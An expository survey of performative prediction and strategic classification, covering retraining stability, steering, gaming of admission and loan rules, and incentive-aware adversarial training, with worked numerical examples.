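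*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the main response to this problem back to two papers from 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices, and Herbert Simon wrote about election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the expected winner (a bandwagon effect) or the expected loser (an underdog effect). All three accepted that publishing a forecast can change the result, and asked whether some forecast would still come true after publication.

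### A forecast that survives its own publication

Suppose a candidate would get 60 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. If a pollster publishes a forecast share $p$, some voters rally to the underdog, and the actual share becomes $R(p) = 0.7 - 0.25p$. Publishing a forecast of 60 per cent makes it wrong, because the candidate then gets 55 per cent. But a published forecast of 56 per cent would be correct, because $R(0.56) = 0.56$.

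Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that a forecast like this exists whenever $R$ is continuous, meaning its graph has no jumps. The graph lies in a square with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0 to 1. The two are equal on the diagonal. At the left edge the forecast is 0 and the outcome can't be lower, so the graph starts on or above the diagonal. At the right edge the forecast is 1 and the outcome can't be higher, so the graph ends on or below it. Because the graph has no jumps, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true. When a forecast covers several quantities at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem replaces this argument.

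This answers Morgenstern only in principle, because the pollster still has to find, without knowing $R$, a forecast that will come true. More than one such forecast may exist. With a strong bandwagon effect, forecasts of 35 and 65 per cent might both come true, and the pollster's choice between them would then decide who wins.

The continuity assumption also fails in ordinary cases. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 70 per cent, and students of a certain kind graduate 80 per cent of the time with help and 60 per cent without it. If the forecast is below 70 per cent, they get help and 80 per cent graduate. If it is 70 per cent or more, they get no help and 60 per cent graduate, so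 no single forecast for these students can be right.

### Models that shape their own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning. The forecasters of the 1950s published one number about a whole market or election, whereas a trained model makes a prediction for each person from features such as income or past loans. People may change these features as well as their outcomes. The model may also be too simple to express the best possible prediction.

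Ordinary training assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map, a function $D$ that takes the model in use, with weights $\theta$, and returns the distribution of data $D(\theta)$ that then appears. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that its own use brings about:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)} \, \ell(z;\theta)$$

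Here $z$ is a data point, usually a person's features and outcome, and $\ell$ is the loss. A model is performatively optimal if no available model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no available model would do better on the data that it has itself produced:

$$\theta_{PS} \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{PS})} \, \ell(z;\theta)$$

A designer can check stability by collecting data while the model is in use, fitting a new model to that data, and seeing whether the new model does better. Checking optimality is much harder because it depends on the data that other models would have produced.

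Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which we can restate as a loan. Let $x = 1$ for applicants with a good credit record and $x = -1$ for those with a poor one, and let $y = 1$ if the applicant repays. The bank predicts a repayment chance of $0.5 + \theta x$ and sets the interest rate accordingly. Low interest makes repayment easier and high interest makes it harder, so the true chance is

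$$0.5 + 0.1x + 0.25\,\theta x$$

The loss is the squared difference between $y$ and the prediction. When the bank uses a model $\theta$, the best fit to the resulting data is $0.1 + 0.25\theta$. A bank that starts at $\theta = 0$ and keeps retraining moves to 0.1, then 0.125, then 0.131, and approaches 0.133. The table shows what happens to the applicants with good records.

| Model $\theta$ | Predicted repayment | Actual repayment | Performative risk |
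|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 60.0% | 0.2500 |
| 0.1 | 60.0% | 62.5% | 0.2350 |
| 0.125 | 62.5% | 63.1% | 0.2328 |
| 0.131 | 63.1% | 63.3% | 0.2324 |
| 0.133 (stable) | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 |
| 0.2 (optimal) | 70.0% | 65.0% | 0.2300 |

The stable model's predictions match the outcomes. The optimal model's predictions are five percentage points too high for good records and five too low for poor ones, but its average loss is lower.

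### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain this by splitting the performative risk of a new model $\theta$ into two parts. If the current model is $\phi$, and $\text{Risk}(\theta, D)$ is the expected loss of $\theta$ on a distribution $D$, then

$$PR(\theta) = \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi)) + \big[\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))\big]$$

The first term is the new model's loss on current data, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The bracketed term is the change in loss from moving the data, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. When the bank switches from the stable model to the optimal one, its loss on current data rises from 0.2322 to 0.2367. The new interest rates then change who repays, which lowers the loss by 0.0067, to 0.2300.

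The bank has made its applicants easier to predict by widening the gap between the two groups. Among those with poor records, the share who repay falls from 36.7 to 35 per cent. The loss doesn't penalise this fall because it measures only prediction error, so "optimal" here means best by the measure the designer chose.

A learned voting rule fits the same scheme if each data point is a ballot profile together with the voters' utilities, and the loss is negative social welfare. The performative risk then measures the welfare voters get after adapting their ballots to the rule. Anil and Bao train on honest ballots, which amounts to assuming that the distribution map is constant. Retraining on real elections drops that assumption, but the designer then sees only the ballots, which may already be tactical, as in the Borda example.

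### Why retraining settles down

Most organisations deal with changing data by retraining, whatever the cause of the change. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this leads to a single stable model, from any starting point, under three conditions:

1. The loss is strongly convex. As the weights change, it curves upwards at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative $\gamma$.
2. The loss is smooth. Its slope with respect to the weights changes by at most $\beta$ times any change in the data point, and by at most $\beta$ times any change in the weights.
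3. The distribution map has a sensitivity $\varepsilon$ below $\gamma/\beta$. (This $\varepsilon$ has nothing to do with an attacker's budget.)

Sensitivity limits how far the data can move when the model changes. Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement with the earth mover's distance, which is the least work, amount times distance, needed to reshape one distribution into another as if it were a pile of earth. The map is $\varepsilon$-sensitive if the distance between the distributions that any two models produce is never more than $\varepsilon$ times the distance between the models' weights. In the loan example, raising $\theta$ by 0.1 changes the outcome of 2.5 per cent of applicants, so the sensitivity is 0.25.

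The main step of the proof shows that retraining brings any two models closer together. Let $G(\theta)$ be the best fit to the data that $\theta$ produces, and compare $G(\theta)$ with $G(\phi)$. On the data from $\phi$, the average loss has zero slope at $G(\phi)$, since that is where it is lowest. Now swap in the data from $\theta$. The data move by at most $\varepsilon\|\theta-\phi\|$, so by smoothness the slope at $G(\phi)$ is at most $\beta\varepsilon\|\theta-\phi\|$. But on these data the lowest point is $G(\theta)$, and strong convexity makes the slope at least $\gamma$ times the distance from it. Putting the two limits together gives

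$$\|G(\theta)-G(\phi)\| \le \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta-\phi\|$$

If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the distance by at most that factor. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one stable model, and retraining gets closer to it in every round. In the loan example, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2, so the factor is 0.25, and the successive distances from the stable model are 0.133, 0.033, 0.008 and 0.002.

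Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is not met. The need for strong convexity is surprising, because without it retraining can fail even when the outcome responds very weakly to the model. For example, let $\theta$ lie between $-1$ and 1, let the loss be $y\theta$, and let the outcome always be $y = 0.01\theta$. If $\theta$ starts at 0.5, the outcome is 0.005 and the best fit is $\theta = -1$. The outcome then becomes $-0.01$ and the best fit is $\theta = 1$. Retraining alternates between these two values forever, although $\theta = 0$ is stable.

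A neural network's loss isn't convex in its weights, so the original theorem doesn't apply to learned voting networks. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a fix by Mehrnaz Mofakhami and colleagues, who assume that people respond to a model's outputs and not to its weights. The loss then only has to be strongly convex in the outputs, which is easy to arrange, though people's response still has to be weak enough. The assumption is also more realistic. The paper cites a remark by Zachary Izzo and colleagues that people generally won't react to particular parameter values.

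In practice, retraining also uses samples, and the sample size needed for Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee grows exponentially with the number of features. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) adds that the more a model changes the data, the harder it becomes to generalise from them. In the worst case, the people in the sample respond in ways that confirm the predictions while the wider population responds in ways that refute them, so the model looks accurate to its designer even though it fails for the population.

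### How far a stable model can be from the best one

Retraining finds stable models, but a designer usually wants an optimal one. Under slightly different conditions, Perdomo and colleagues proved that the two can't be far apart:

$$\|\theta_{PO}-\theta_{PS}\| \le \frac{2L_z\varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

where $\theta_{PO}$ is the optimal model and $L_z$ limits how much the loss can change per unit of change in the data point. The split into learning and steering shows why. Moving a distance $d$ away from the stable model raises the loss on current data by at least $\gamma d^2/2$. Steering can lower the loss by at most $L_z\varepsilon d$, because the data can't move further than $\varepsilon d$. For large $d$ the squared term wins, so the move can pay only if $d$ is no more than $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$.

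In the loan example, with $\theta$ allowed to range from 0 to 1, $L_z$ is 2 and the bound is 0.5, while the actual distance is 0.067. A bound of half the allowed range isn't much help, and it gets worse as the response gets stronger.

Finding the optimal model takes experiments, because nobody can see what data a model will produce before using it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method by Meena Jagadeesan and colleagues that uses the data from one model to rule out others. Suppose the bank is using its stable model and is considering $\theta = 0.7$. On current data, that model's loss would be 0.553. Steering could lower that by at most $2 \times 0.25 \times 0.567 = 0.283$, to 0.270, which is still worse than the 0.232 the bank already has. The bank can reject this model without trying it on anyone, provided it knows an upper limit on the sensitivity.

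Outside the theorem's conditions, retraining can also lead to bad results. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, reviewed 84 works and collected several such criticisms. Retraining may reach different stable models from different starting points. The model may also rely increasingly on the majority, because groups it serves badly drop out of the data. One remedy they list protects underrepresented groups by retraining against the worst case among a set of possible distributions.

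### When the model's influence is strong

The requirement of a weak response is the theorem's most awkward one. On a video platform, what people watch depends heavily on what the platform's model puts in front of them. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can still converge if the outcome has some part that doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of the video. Hardt calls this part the stable signal. The method adds a penalty to the loss that pulls predictions towards zero. With stable part $s$, feedback strength $b$ and penalty weight $\lambda$, each prediction $f$ then follows

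$$f_{t+1} = \frac{s + b f_t}{1+\lambda}$$

Suppose people would watch video A for 1 minute and video B for 2 minutes whatever the platform predicted, and each predicted minute adds 1.5 minutes of actual watching. Without a penalty, the predictions grow without limit as the platform retrains. With a penalty of $\lambda = 3$, they settle at 0.4 minutes for A and 0.8 for B. Even if the platform first predicts 10 minutes for A and none for B, B, the better video, has the higher prediction after four rounds of retraining.

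The predictions are badly wrong, since people actually watch A for 1.6 minutes and B for 3.2. Only the ranking and the proportions are right. That may be enough for a rule that picks a winner, but a rule that sets payments needs the correct amounts. Hardt shows how to recover them when the feedback is constant. In the loan example, the first two retrainings change $\theta$ by 0.1 and then 0.025. The ratio of these changes, 0.25, is the feedback strength, so the bank can move directly to the stable model at $0.1/(1-0.25)$.

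Hardt concludes that even if a click is 90 per cent display ranking and 10 per cent quality, repeated retraining will eventually settle on quality. This assumes the feedback is equally strong for every item. Hardt also shows that the ranking can go wrong when it isn't. If each predicted minute adds 3.5 minutes for A and still 1.5 for B, the same penalty gives 2 for A and 0.8 for B, so A ranks first despite being the worse video. A heavier penalty would restore the correct order. Unequal feedback seems likely when people game a rule, because some can respond more easily than others.

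### Accurate predictions that nobody should want

Perdomo's 2025 paper returns to Morgenstern's question and drops the continuity assumption. It proves that a designer can always find accurate predictions, efficiently and without knowing how people respond, as long as outcomes stay within fixed limits and predictions affect outcomes but not features. Accurate here means calibrated, so that among people given a 30 per cent chance of an outcome, about 30 per cent have it. The designer can also require calibration within many overlapping groups at once, which researchers call multicalibration.

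One suitable algorithm, K29, makes predictions for people one at a time and learns each outcome before the next person arrives. For a new person, it considers each possible prediction $p$ and adds up its past errors (outcome minus prediction), giving more weight to cases that resemble this person and this $p$. If the sum is positive or zero at $p = 1$, past predictions have been too low, so it predicts 1. If the sum is negative or zero at $p = 0$, it predicts 0. Otherwise it searches for a $p$ at which the sum is zero. Whatever the outcome, the new error can't reinforce the past errors. The total error therefore grows only with the square root of the number of people, so the average error shrinks towards zero. The final predictor picks one of the algorithm's past versions at random for each new person.

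Randomizing the prediction gets around the missing fixed point. Suppose there are no features, and a prediction of $p$ makes the true chance $p + 0.01$ if $p$ is at most 0.5 and $p - 0.01$ if it is higher. No single prediction is right. But a predictor that chooses at random between 0.5 and a number just above it, with equal probability, is right on average, because it is too low by 0.01 half the time and too high by 0.01 the other half. No test that changes smoothly with the prediction can detect more than a tiny error.

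Perdomo uses the same example to show that this can be a poor result. The calibrated predictor gives a probability of about 0.5 every time, and its squared error is about 0.25, the highest of any prediction in this example. Always predicting 0 would make the outcome happen only 1 per cent of the time, for an error of 0.01. For yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, Perdomo also proves that predictions which pass enough calibration tests are performatively stable. Stability is therefore attainable much more widely than the 2020 theorem suggested, but stable predictions can still have large errors.

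Fybish and Susnjak describe a medical case in which predictions can harm patients as well as distort the data. A hospital's model predicts that a patient will die, the doctors switch from life-saving treatment to supportive care, and the patient dies. The prediction then looks correct in the records, and retraining on them strengthens it. A model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital can fail in the opposite direction. Its warnings prompt extra care that keeps patients well, and retraining on the good results makes it underestimate the risk to later patients who may not get that care.

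Perdomo's guarantee doesn't directly apply to most gaming of learned voting and allocation rules, because a person who files a false report changes the rule's input, which the proof assumes is fixed.

### Breadth, missing data and memory

The distribution map covers almost any response to a model. Kehrenberg and colleagues observe that it includes many other fields, and even an adversarial attack fits, since it changes the inputs according to the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner count this simplicity as a virtue. It lets Perdomo and colleagues prove their theorems without knowing how hard it is for people to change their features. But *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) points out that the framework assumes a smooth response, whereas other models of strategic behaviour start from people's utilities. A distribution map shows how reports change, but without utilities nobody can work out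 whether a misreport benefited the person who made it, or compute anyone's regret.

Researchers usually handle this breadth by studying narrower families of maps. In the most common family that Kehrenberg and colleagues describe, each person has a data point from before any model was in use, and a fixed formula transforms it according to the model. This family includes strategic classification, in which people spend money or effort to change their features and get a better decision. Perdomo's 2025 setting is another narrow case, in which only the outcome changes.

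*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) objects that the original framework compares models only with one another, and not with using no model at all. A hospital needs that second comparison to tell whether its model has done more harm than good.

The lack of realistic data is a more serious weakness. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has recorded a distribution map from real deployments. To record one, researchers would have to deploy many different models and wait for people to respond to each, which could take years for loans and might be unethical. The results would also apply only to the models they had tried. Most experiments therefore add an invented response to a real data set. Perdomo and colleagues did this with credit records, letting simulated applicants change features such as their number of open credit lines to lower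 their predicted risk of default. Such an experiment can check the mathematics but can't show whether real applicants behave that way. Some researchers have since measured responses in the field, mostly in cases where predictions change people's outcomes but not their features.

Kehrenberg and colleagues report two ways to handle an unknown map. Licong Lin and Tijana Zrnic deploy a range of models, fit a simple formula to the responses, and choose the model that would be best if the formula were true. They argue that this is often worth doing even when the formula is somewhat wrong. Songkai Xue and Yuekai Sun consider a set of maps close to the best guess and choose the model that does best in the worst case.

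The original framework also assumes that the population has no memory. A given model always produces the same data, regardless of earlier models, and the data have fully adjusted by the time anyone retrains. Gavin Brown and colleagues replaced the distribution map with a transition map, which depends on both the previous distribution and the model. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a simple version in which a fixed share of people stay as they were in each round and the rest respond to the current model. If half of the bank's applicants adjust each time, retraining from $\theta = 0$ gives 0.1, 0.113, 0.120 and 0.125, approaching the same stable value of 0.133. Brown and colleagues proved that retraining also converges in such settings, under conditions like the original ones, although their bound on the distance between the stable and optimal models is looser by a factor of $1/(1-\varepsilon)$.

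Memory of this kind only slows the response down. People can also remember whether past predictions were right, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention work by António Góis and colleagues in which inaccurate predictions reduce users' trust in a model and so change its influence. The bank's optimal model would be open to this problem, because it predicts that 70 per cent of applicants with good records will repay when 65 per cent do. If loan officers notice and start to give the predictions less weight, the interest rates will no longer follow them, and the bank will lose what it gained from steering.

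## Describing the people who might game the rule

To predict how people will respond to a rule before using it, a designer needs a threat model that describes self-interested people instead of saboteurs. It must cover what each person wants, which inputs they control, how much money or effort a change takes, what they know, and whether they act together.

| | Altered photograph | Ballot | Benefit claim |
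|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Any wrong label | A winner the voter likes better | Approval, or a larger payment |
| Inputs | Every pixel | One ballot | Details the claimant supplies |
| Limit or cost | 8 brightness levels per pixel | None, or a number of swaps | Price of a forged document, risk of a penalty |
| Knowledge | The network's weights | The rule and a poll | Published criteria, other people's results |
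| Acting together | One attacker alters all the images | A group of voters up to some size | Advisers who coach many claimants |

An applicant whom the rule would approve anyway gains nothing by changing a report, and Vorobeychik thinks it reasonable to suppose that only a small fraction of people are strategic. He also distinguishes self-reported details, which people can simply misstate, from details that come from a neutral third party, such as exam scores, which people can change only with money or effort.

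### Limits that fit votes and claims

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, limit how much each pixel can change so that the altered image still looks like the original. Officials have no original to compare a ballot with, and they accept any ranking, so the natural limit is one ballot per voter with no restriction on its content.

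A designer may still want to count swaps of neighbouring candidates, because voters may dislike straying far from their honest ranking or may only be able to work out simple lies. In the Borda example, the third voter needed two swaps to turn a, b, c, d into a, c, d, b. One swap, to a, c, b, d, would have produced only a tie at 7 points. With four candidates, a limit of two swaps leaves 9 of the 24 possible ballots, and with ten candidates it leaves 54 of over 3.6 million. This makes the search for lies much easier, but the result covers only voters who keep to the limit.

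Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, use a more general device, a manipulation graph. Each possible report is a point, a line joins two reports if a person can turn one into the other, and the cost of a longer change is the total along the shortest path. For ballots, a line could join any two rankings that differ by one swap. For claims, each line could have a price. If a forged payslip costs €50 and brings a 5 per cent chance of a €2,000 fine, the expected cost is €150, so forging one isn't worthwhile if the benefit is smaller than that.

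A good rule can be harder to learn when people have more reports they can switch to. Suppose one of about a thousand candidate rules is perfect. If nobody games the rule, a learner who always follows the majority of the remaining candidates makes at most ten mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that if people can switch to any of a thousand other reports, every learner that doesn't use chance can be forced to make about a thousand mistakes, because each mistake may eliminate only one candidate.

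A threat model also needs to limit the size of coalitions. If it allows 1,000 of 10,000 voters to collude, far more than a coalition usually needs, hardly any common rule can withstand the attack. People who don't collude can also affect one another. Vorobeychik points out that when a college has only $k$ places, whether a better application gets someone in depends on what everybody else submits, so the designer has to analyse a game among the applicants.

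How much people know about the rule is often the least certain part of the description. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) notes that researchers usually assume people know the rule exactly, and studies people who must estimate it from data, such as other people's features. Ahmadi and colleagues found that secrecy can hurt the designer when the learner picks a rule at random each round. If people know only the odds when they respond, the learner can make several times as many mistakes as the best fixed rule, but its average disadvantage shrinks towards zero if they see the chosen rule first.

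### The rule moves first

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, turned this kind of description into a game with two players. Jury publishes a classifier $f$, which gives 1 for acceptance and $-1$ for rejection. Contestant, who stands for the whole population, sees $f$ and may change each person's features from $x$ to $y$ at a cost $c(x,y)$. The best response is

$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{y} \; f(y) - c(x,y)$$

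Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so people change their features only if they can reach an accepted point for less than 2. Jury's payoff is the share of people whom $f$ classifies correctly after any changes, judged by their original features. Economists call this a Stackelberg game because one side commits first. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) credits Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer with one of the first versions, designed for spam filters.

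Hardt and colleagues begin with a finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. If a school used this for admissions, parents would soon buy books they don't read. Suppose that the number of books in a home is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and that children do well if their home had at least 60 before anyone knew the rule. Admission is worth €200 to a family and a book costs €10, so a family will buy up to 20 books to get a child in.

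If the school admits children from homes with 60 books, every family with more than 40 gets in, and the school decides wrongly in 20 per cent of cases. If it asks for 80, families with 60 or more buy what they need, the rest give up, and every decision is right. The correct threshold depends on the price of a book:

| Price of a book | Most a family will buy | Wrong decisions at threshold 60 | Wrong decisions at threshold 80 |
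|---|---|---|---|
| Too high for anyone to buy | 0 | 0% | 20% |
| €20 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| €10 | 20 | 20% | 0% |
| €5 | 40 | 40% | 20% |

So the higher threshold is better whenever families will buy more than ten books, even if the designer has the price badly wrong. Hardt and colleagues found something similar using data on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They gave simulated spammers a cost for each change, based roughly on lost revenue. Their method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the cost function was quite inaccurate.

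Jury's payoff doesn't include what the higher threshold costs families. Those with between 60 and 80 books spend an average of €100 to prove something that was already true of them.

Hardt and colleagues get an efficient method for data with many features by assuming that the costs of changing features are separable. This roughly means that each set of features has a score, and the cost of moving to another set is the increase in score, or zero if the score doesn't rise. People can then move at no cost among sets with the same score, so a classifier gains nothing by telling those sets apart. Jury only has to choose a threshold on the score, and can find a nearly optimal one from a moderate number of examples.

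*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* objects that under this assumption, for any two people, at least one could take on the other's features for free. For example, a family with many books and a child with weak exam results could trade the books for strong results at no cost, as long as the books were worth more than the coaching. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore also considers local optima, which are classifiers that no small change can improve.

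This kind of threat model also supplies the distribution map taken as given in the last section. Perdomo and colleagues define the map as a procedure that draws a person from the original population, computes their best response to the current model, and outputs the new features with the old outcome. The best classifier for Jury is then the performatively optimal one. Fybish and Susnjak describe work that instead estimates people's costs and benefits from data and infers the map from them.

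### Faking a feature or improving what it measures

Keeping the old outcome is a strong assumption, because it means that people remain as likely as before to repay the loan or pass the exam, whatever they do to their features. Ahmadi and colleagues give an example where this is plausible, in which holding several credit cards can raise someone's credit score without making them any better at repaying. The assumption isn't plausible in an example from Kehrenberg and colleagues, where an applicant moves to a better-paid job. The move raises a feature in the model and also makes the applicant more likely to repay.

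The two cases call for opposite decisions. Suppose books still cost €10, but the children read them, and any child in a home with at least 60 books does well. At a threshold of 60, families with 40 to 60 books buy enough to qualify, so 60 per cent of all children do well, and the school admits exactly those children. At a threshold of 80, which stopped the fakers in the earlier case, the same families buy no extra books, so their children, a fifth of the total, do not improve and only 40 per cent of all children do well.

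A designer has to look at outcomes to tell which case applies, because the purchases look the same in the features. If children from homes that recently reached 60 books do as well as children from homes that always had that many, the relation between feature and outcome still holds, and the rule needs no correction.

Buying unread books also isn't lying, since a family that reports 80 books has them, and an inspector who visits will find them. Hardt and colleagues define gaming as getting an unintended advantage by methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules", so much of the behavior studied in strategic classification involves no misreport, and checking documents won't catch it. Ballots have no equivalent of improvement, because ranking b last doesn't make a voter dislike b.

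### Opponents with aims of their own

Adversarial training prepares a model for an opponent who wants it to fail. In the book example, such an opponent could raise or lower any family's book count by up to 20. By moving weak pupils above the threshold and strong ones below it, the opponent causes 40 per cent errors at every threshold from 40 to 80, the same rate the school would get by rejecting everybody. Real families only want to get in, so the school makes no errors with them if it sets the threshold at 80.

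Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries with Incentives*, carried this idea over to image classifiers. They describe an opponent by a table $u(y,\hat y)$, which gives the opponent's gain when an image with true label $y$ receives the label $\hat y$. Someone tampering with road signs may gain from having "stop" read as "yield" but nothing from having "no left turn" read as "right turn only". The designer lists the tables that seem plausible, which Ehrenberg and colleagues call an incentive uncertainty set $U$, and trains against the worst of them:

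$$\min_{f} \max_{u \in U} \; \mathbb{E}\; \ell\big(y, f(x+\delta_u)\big), \qquad \delta_u = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} u\big(y, f(x+\delta)\big)$$

If $U$ contains every possible table, the worst is the one with the same reward for every error, because an opponent with fewer targets can use only some of the same attacks. Strategic training then becomes adversarial training. If $U$ contains only the table of an opponent who gains nothing from any change, strategic training becomes ordinary training.

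They first measured how much accuracy adversarial training loses when the opponent is not fully hostile. On CIFAR-10, with the usual budget of 8/255, an adversarially trained network scored 45.5 per cent under a full attack. It averaged 58.5 per cent against opponents with three acceptable wrong labels for each class, and 69.9 per cent against opponents with a single target for each class. The single-target results ranged from 59.8 to 77.3 per cent, so accuracy depends on which label the opponent wants as well as on how many it would accept. With no attack, the network scored 79.8 per cent, 13.3 points below an ordinary network's 93.1.

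The next table compares strategic and adversarial training for the same type of network. In each pair, the strategically trained network comes first.

| Opponent the designer prepares for | Accuracy against that opponent | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known target per class | 76.6 / 68.6 | 90.6 / 79.8 | 30.2 / 45.5 |
| Wants animals read as vehicles, or the reverse | 73.4 / 67.4 | 85.1 / 79.8 | 33.4 / 45.5 |
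| Wants errors within animals or within vehicles | 52.5 / 49.6 | 78.9 / 79.8 | 40.7 / 45.5 |
| Wants a label higher in some fixed order | 61.0 / 58.5 | 83.3 / 81.7 | 37.6 / 48.0 |

Knowing an opponent's aims helps most when those aims are hard to achieve. Making a dog look like a truck is difficult, and a network can be good at preventing it if it doesn't also have to tell dogs from cats under attack. Knowing that an opponent will only attack within a category, such as by making a dog look like a cat, helps little because most attacks on an adversarially trained network already do that.

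On CIFAR-100, the network trained against a known single-target opponent scored 76.4 per cent under that opponent's attack but only 53.9 per cent on untouched images. The first score looks too high, because an attack shouldn't make images easier to recognise and even an ordinary network scored only 74.1 per cent on untouched images. The likely explanation is that the alteration depends on the true label and the network has learned to infer the label from it. An opponent who noticed this could change tactics, so the gain of 25.9 points over adversarial training probably overstates the protection.

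A wrong guess about attackers' incentives can lower accuracy by more than a right guess raises it. Ehrenberg and colleagues trained a VGG network to resist only attacks that turn animals into vehicles or the reverse. Against those attacks it scored 69.8 per cent, compared with 56.8 for adversarial training. When an attacker who knew about this gap instead tried to turn animals into other animals or vehicles into other vehicles, the scores were 23.8 and 46.4. The guess therefore added 13.0 points when it was right and lost 22.6 when it was wrong, so it has to be right more than about 63 per cent of the time to improve average accuracy under attack. The case for guessing is stronger if most images are unaltered, because the network was also 12.6 points more accurate on those.

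A designer can hedge by training mostly against the expected opponent and otherwise against random single-target ones. Even with 80 per cent of the training on random opponents, strategic training did better than adversarial training when the designer had guessed the opponent correctly, including for the hardest single-target opponent found. But for the worst wrong guess, no amount of hedging did as well as adversarial training.

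The last row of the table is closest to voting and claims. Ehrenberg and colleagues describe a seller who edits a photograph so that an online marketplace rates an item more highly. If the classifier has underrated a good item, the edit may correct the error, which benefits both sides. Hardt and colleagues make the same point about a good student who gets into a good college. A voter's true ranking is also an order of this kind. In the Borda example, the third voter wanted only a to win, whereas a hostile opponent would have accepted any winner other than b.

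### Is adversarial training the same as retraining?

Kehrenberg and colleagues connect adversarial examples to performative prediction. They count an attack as a distribution map, call adversarial training "equivalent to" repeated gradient descent, and say that robustness parallels performative stability.

An attack is a distribution map by definition. Adversarial training follows the same procedure as repeated gradient descent, in which the designer collects data under the current model, takes one small step that lowers the loss on those data, puts the new model into use and repeats. In adversarial training, the data are freshly attacked images. Both methods treat the data as fixed during each step, even though the data will change once the new model is in use.

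Whether this is a mistake depends on who is responding. Write $L(\theta, r)$ for the loss of a model $\theta$ when people respond with $r$, and let $r(\theta)$ be their response to $\theta$. The full effect of a small change in the model is

$$\frac{d}{d\theta} L\big(\theta, r(\theta)\big) = \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} + \frac{dr}{d\theta}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial r}$$

Both procedures use only the first term and leave out the second, which is the effect of steering. If the opponent chooses $r$ to make $L$ as large as possible, no small change in $r$ can raise $L$, so $\partial L/\partial r$ is zero and the second term disappears. If the attack is at the edge of its budget, $\partial L/\partial r$ need not be zero, but the budget forbids the only moves that would raise $L$, so the conclusion is the same. Economists call this the envelope theorem. Mądry and colleagues use a closely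 related result, Danskin's theorem, to justify adversarial training.

For example, let the loss be $L = \theta^2 + 2\theta r - r^2$. The opponent's most harmful response is $r = \theta$, so at $\theta = 1$ the loss is 2. If $\theta$ drops to 0.9 and the opponent stays at $r = 1$, the loss falls to 1.61. If the opponent adjusts to $r = 0.9$, it falls to 1.62. Ignoring the adjustment causes an error of 0.01, which shrinks with the square of the step.

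People with other aims don't choose the $r$ that maximises $L$, so the second term usually remains. Suppose books cost €10, nobody reads them, and the school starts with a threshold of 60 books. Each year it raises the threshold by one book if the latest records suggest that this would reduce errors. At first, all the families who bought books have weak pupils, so the threshold rises until it reaches 70. The families who have bought books to reach 70 include as many strong pupils as weak ones, so the records suggest that a threshold of 71 would turn away equal numbers of both and leave errors unchanged. In fact, the families of strong pupils would buy one more book and some families of weak pupils would give up. The school stays at 70 with 10 per cent errors, although it would have had none if it had continued to 80.

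The threshold of 70 is stable but not optimal. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) gives the general reason: a designer who collects data only after each change never learns how the data would respond to the next one. The bank in the last section has the same problem. At its stable model, the first term is zero but the second is $-0.067$, so raising $\theta$ would still lower the loss.

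Kehrenberg and colleagues' comparison between robustness and stability therefore needs qualifying when the opponent's gain is exactly the model's loss. In that case, the model with the lowest loss under attack is performatively optimal by definition, and adversarial training moves towards it because the term it leaves out is zero. Their formal definition of an attack doesn't quite fit this case, though, because they define it as the smallest change that flips the output, and an attacker who stops as soon as the label flips isn't maximising the loss.

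Danskin's theorem also guarantees less than adversarial training seems to require. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out that the theorem doesn't strictly apply when the attack misses the true maximum, as PGD often does. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023), Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues found an error in what Mądry and colleagues derived from the theorem. If several attacks are equally harmful, a step that weakens one may strengthen another. Suppose two attacks cause losses of $1+\theta$ and $1-\theta$, and $\theta$ is 0. Training on the first alone lowers $\theta$ to, say, $-0.1$, which raises the worst loss from 1 to 1.1. Latorre and colleagues propose a corrected step, which improved robustness faster early in training. But PGD training still works better for a common type of network, and they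 say current theory can't explain why.

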